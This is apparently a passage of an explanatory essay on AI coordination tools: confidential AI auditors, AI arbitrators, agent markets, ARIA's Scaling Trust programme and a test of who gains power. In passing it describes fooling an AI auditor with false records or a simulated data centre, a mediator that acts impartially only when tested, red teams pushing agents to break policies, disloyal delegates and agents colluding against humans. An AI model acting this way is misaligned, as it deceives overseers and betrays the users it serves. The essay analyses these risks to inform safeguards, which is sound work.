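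In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an option the parties could renegotiate failed to protect such investments between two AI agents, although it had increased investment in an experiment with people. An option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game. Its price had to be above both the cost and the value of the unadapted product, but below the value of the adapted one, as 9 is here. Both sides must also be able to commit to not renegotiating, which is difficult because, if A refuses to pay 9, both would do better to agree on a lower price than to waste the part.

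### Checking compliance without revealing secrets

After signing, A has to show that it isn't training military AI, but it doesn't want C to see what else it is training. Confidential monitoring could make such a deal possible. A and C hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor examines A's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both sides. It also reports whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

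Forethought considers this one of the hardest tools to build, because the most useful versions must be very reliable. A could show the auditor false records or even a simulated data centre. C would also want proof that the auditor was running the agreed program and couldn't secretly send information to A. Audits of companies' finances or supply chains might be a good place to start.

A deposit can make up for some missed violations. Suppose A loses its deposit whenever the auditor reports a violation. The auditor catches half of all violations but wrongly accuses an honest A 5 per cent of the time. Cheating gains A 2 units and raises its chance of losing the deposit by 45 percentage points, so a deposit of 5 units is enough to deter it. If the auditor catches only 10 per cent of violations, with the same rate of false alarms, the deposit has to be more than 40 units. False alarms would then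 cost an honest A about 2 units on average, so a larger deposit is a poor substitute for a better auditor.

Citizens could use similar technology to check their own governments. Under structured transparency, an institution puts its internal records into a secure system, where AI compares them with its public statements and reports inconsistencies without publishing the records. Forethought suggests this might prevent scandals like the British Post Office's, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. In the case of A and C, A's parliament might discover that its government was breaking the treaty.

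Oversight bodies could already use AI to examine records they are entitled to see. Continuous access to more records would probably require new laws, which the institutions being overseen might resist. AI could also help those institutions falsify their records.

### Deciding disputes

Suppose A does train a model to steer drones. A says the drones will carry parcels, and C says they will carry weapons. Under a clause both signed, an AI arbitrator gathers evidence, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable points of view, and explains its decision. It then returns the deposit or pays it out. Either side can pay a small fee for a more thorough review or a larger fee to involve human auditors, and could eventually go to court.

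Cheap arbitration makes it worth signing contracts that might lead to a dispute. If a contract would bring C 1 unit but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a dispute that costs C 10 units, C should refuse it. If arbitration cuts that cost to 1 unit, C can expect to gain 0.8 units.

Current models can perform basic versions of most of these steps. They are least suited to important cases that depend on conflicting evidence about physical events, such as what the drones carried. People also need good reason to believe that the arbitrator is neutral, and courts have to recognise its decisions. Arbitration can establish who broke the deal, but no court has authority over A and C. If A rejects the ruling, C has to rely on the deposit and on its ability to cut off the electricity, so the commitment problem remains.

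### Designing a market for AI agents

Delegates might eventually make millions of small deals a day, too many for people to monitor. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast market of AI agents to grow without anyone planning it. They argue that its designers should pay attention to its permeability, meaning how much it and the human economy affect each other.

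Automated trading probably triggered the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, and trading by AI agents could fail in a similar way. A separate currency for the agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could help contain such a failure. But a completely separate market would be useless, because agents have to obtain real things for their users. No single company or state can choose how separate the agents' market is from the ordinary economy, since that depends on what all of them do.

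Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same budget of agent currency, which their delegates could spend on shared resources such as computing time. If two delegates want the same holiday accommodation, for example, one could give way in return for currency to spend on something its user cares about more. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody should prefer another person's purchases and remaining money to their own.

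Permeability affects whether budgets stay equal. Suppose A, B and C each get 100 credits and receive time on a shared computing cluster in proportion to the credits they spend. If all three spend their full budgets, each gets a third of the time. If C first sells 60 credits to A for ordinary money, A gets 53 per cent of the time and C gets 13 per cent, and the concentration index for computing time rises from 0.33 to 0.41. A ban on such sales would keep computing time evenly spread, but it would also stop C from making a trade it wants.

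Even with equal budgets, better delegates may bid more skilfully, and people without delegates may get nothing. Someone could also claim thousands of budgets by creating fake users. To prevent this, users might have to prove that they are separate human beings, perhaps with an iris scan or through links to people the system has already verified.

Agents that have never met also need a reason to trust each other. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement, such as a marketplace's confirmation that a seller completed its past deals. The seller keeps the credential, and any buyer can check the signature. This lets sellers carry their reputations between platforms, but a credential is only as trustworthy as whoever issued it. Tomašev and colleagues think regulators might revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, or even make it illegal to deal with unregistered ones.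 If A controlled the registry, it could use these powers to exclude C's delegates from the market.

### ARIA's programme and its first results

The research funder ARIA is trying to build many of these tools through a £49.8 million programme (*Scaling Trust call for proposals*, 2026). The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), divides an agent's work into four steps. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, negotiates a policy with the other side, finds or designs a secure way to carry it out, and reports the result in a form the user can check.

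One goal is "verifiable forgetting", in which a lender could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision. ARIA believes it can make progress even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned". This seems plausible for preventing leaks, since encryption can protect data regardless of an agent's goals, but it can't stop a disloyal delegate from accepting a bad price.

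ARIA plans to test the tools in an Arena, where agents will run organisations in a small economy with real products and payments. It will score agents on how well they complete tasks and obey their security policies. Rival "red teams" will try to make the agents break those policies. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, the Arena's opening has moved from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027, so there are no competition results yet.

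The first results come from 14 short projects that ended in February 2026. In an interview about one of them, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that AI agents negotiated useful contracts and enforced them as smart contracts on blockchains, and he claims that nobody can undermine such enforcement. The interview gives no figures, and the work involved only two agents at a time. The demonstration is promising but still a long way from enforcing a treaty. A smart contract could transfer A's deposit to C automatically, but it couldn't make C's power stations deliver electricity.

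### Help for plotters and platform owners

The same tools could help people fix prices, organise crime or plan a coup. Suppose one officer in ten would join a coup. If a plotter approaches five colleagues at random, the chance that all five would join is only 1 in 100,000, and any loyal officer among them could report the plot. Real plotters choose more carefully, but the risk of exposure still protects the government. A confidential matching system that revealed interest only when it was mutual would remove much of this risk.

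The same system could help loyal officers learn how many of their colleagues would refuse an illegal order. Making the matches public would help these officers and hurt the plotters, at least in a democracy where the officers have nothing to fear from the law. Under a dictator who punishes dissent, publishing the matches would expose his opponents.

Easier coordination could in principle help large groups most, because small groups already find it easier to agree. But Forethought expects governments and large public groups to adopt some of these tools late, because commercial incentives affect them less and the tools may need a lot of computing power. Companies could therefore use them to collude for years before customers or workers had anything similar.

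Whoever runs a shared system could gain even more. If A secretly controlled the mediator, it could see what C would accept and offer C a deal worth 0.5 units instead of 5.5. C would have no evidence that a better deal existed. If A also controlled the auditor and the arbitrator, it could certify its own compliance and win every dispute.

ARIA wants to avoid such "single points of control" by letting agents find each other, negotiate and verify promises directly. This could stop a platform owner from reading everyone's deals. But someone would still have to make the secure chips, update the software and issue the credentials. ARIA also recognises that teaching agents cryptography might help them collude against humans.

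### Whether "defence-favoured" is a good enough test

Forethought wants to speed up only some kinds of coordination technology. It favours carefully run projects that choose designs with less potential for harm, which it calls "defence-favoured". One example is facilitation that everyone can inspect. Another is "charter tech", a tool for analysing a constitution or treaty, predicting how people might abuse it, and suggesting safer rules. Forethought thinks charter tech could be very beneficial if it is transparent and widely available.

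Charter tech shows why these criteria aren't enough. Suppose a draft treaty has 20 loopholes. A's tool finds 18 of them, and C's finds only 12 of those. If C insists on closing those 12 before it signs, A can still exploit the other 6. If both have A's tool, C can insist on closing all 18. After signing, however, C needs A's consent to close a loophole, but A can exploit one alone. Equal access to the tool can therefore protect C before signing and help A afterwards.

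Forethought also argues that someone will build these tools anyway, so careful developers should get involved early and influence which versions spread. This is a good reason to work on safeguards, but it doesn't help developers tell a safe design from a dangerous one. Careful developers can also lose control of their work, especially if they publish the code and others remove the safeguards. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which designs are best.

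### Five questions to ask about a tool

A more useful test would look at who gains power from a particular tool in a particular setting. Five questions can help with this.

| Question | How failure might appear |
|---|---|
| Who can use it? | A's delegates can search through thousands of possible deals, while C can afford only ten |
| Who can inspect it? | The owner publishes the code, but nobody can confirm that its servers run that code |
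| Who can switch it off? | C loses access whenever it has a dispute with A |
| Can users leave? | Fees rise and the service gets worse, but nobody moves to a rival |
| Does it help broad groups more than narrow ones? | Landlords' rents rise together, while tenants still negotiate alone |

Free software doesn't guarantee equal access if running it is expensive, so ARIA plans to give computing credits and hardware kits to smaller teams in its Arena.

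Inspectors could test a mediator for bias much as they could test delegates for disloyalty, by submitting the same negotiation twice and swapping only the names of A and C. If A gets more in both positions, the mediator is probably biased. The mediator's owner must not know which negotiations are tests, or it could make the mediator act impartially only during those tests.

If A can shut down a tool without C's agreement, it can cut C off at a critical moment, but if nobody can shut it down, a smart contract may keep carrying out a mistaken ruling. One compromise would be to let either side pause a disputed payment for a few days but require both to agree before cancelling it.

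Users can leave a platform more easily if they can take their credentials and records with them. Suppose C gains 5 units a year on A's platform, but would gain only 3 a year for its first two years on a rival platform, because nobody there knows its record. A could then charge C nearly 4 units in extra fees over those two years without giving C a reason to leave. If C could take its record with it, the extra fees A could charge would be much smaller.

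A regulator assessing a tool has to consider how quickly each group can act with it, as well as how much time it saves them. Suppose a tool cuts the time that 10,000 tenants need to organise from a year to a month, and the time that three landlords need from a week to a minute. The tenants save far more time, but the landlords could still agree on higher rents and impose them before the tenants were ready to respond.
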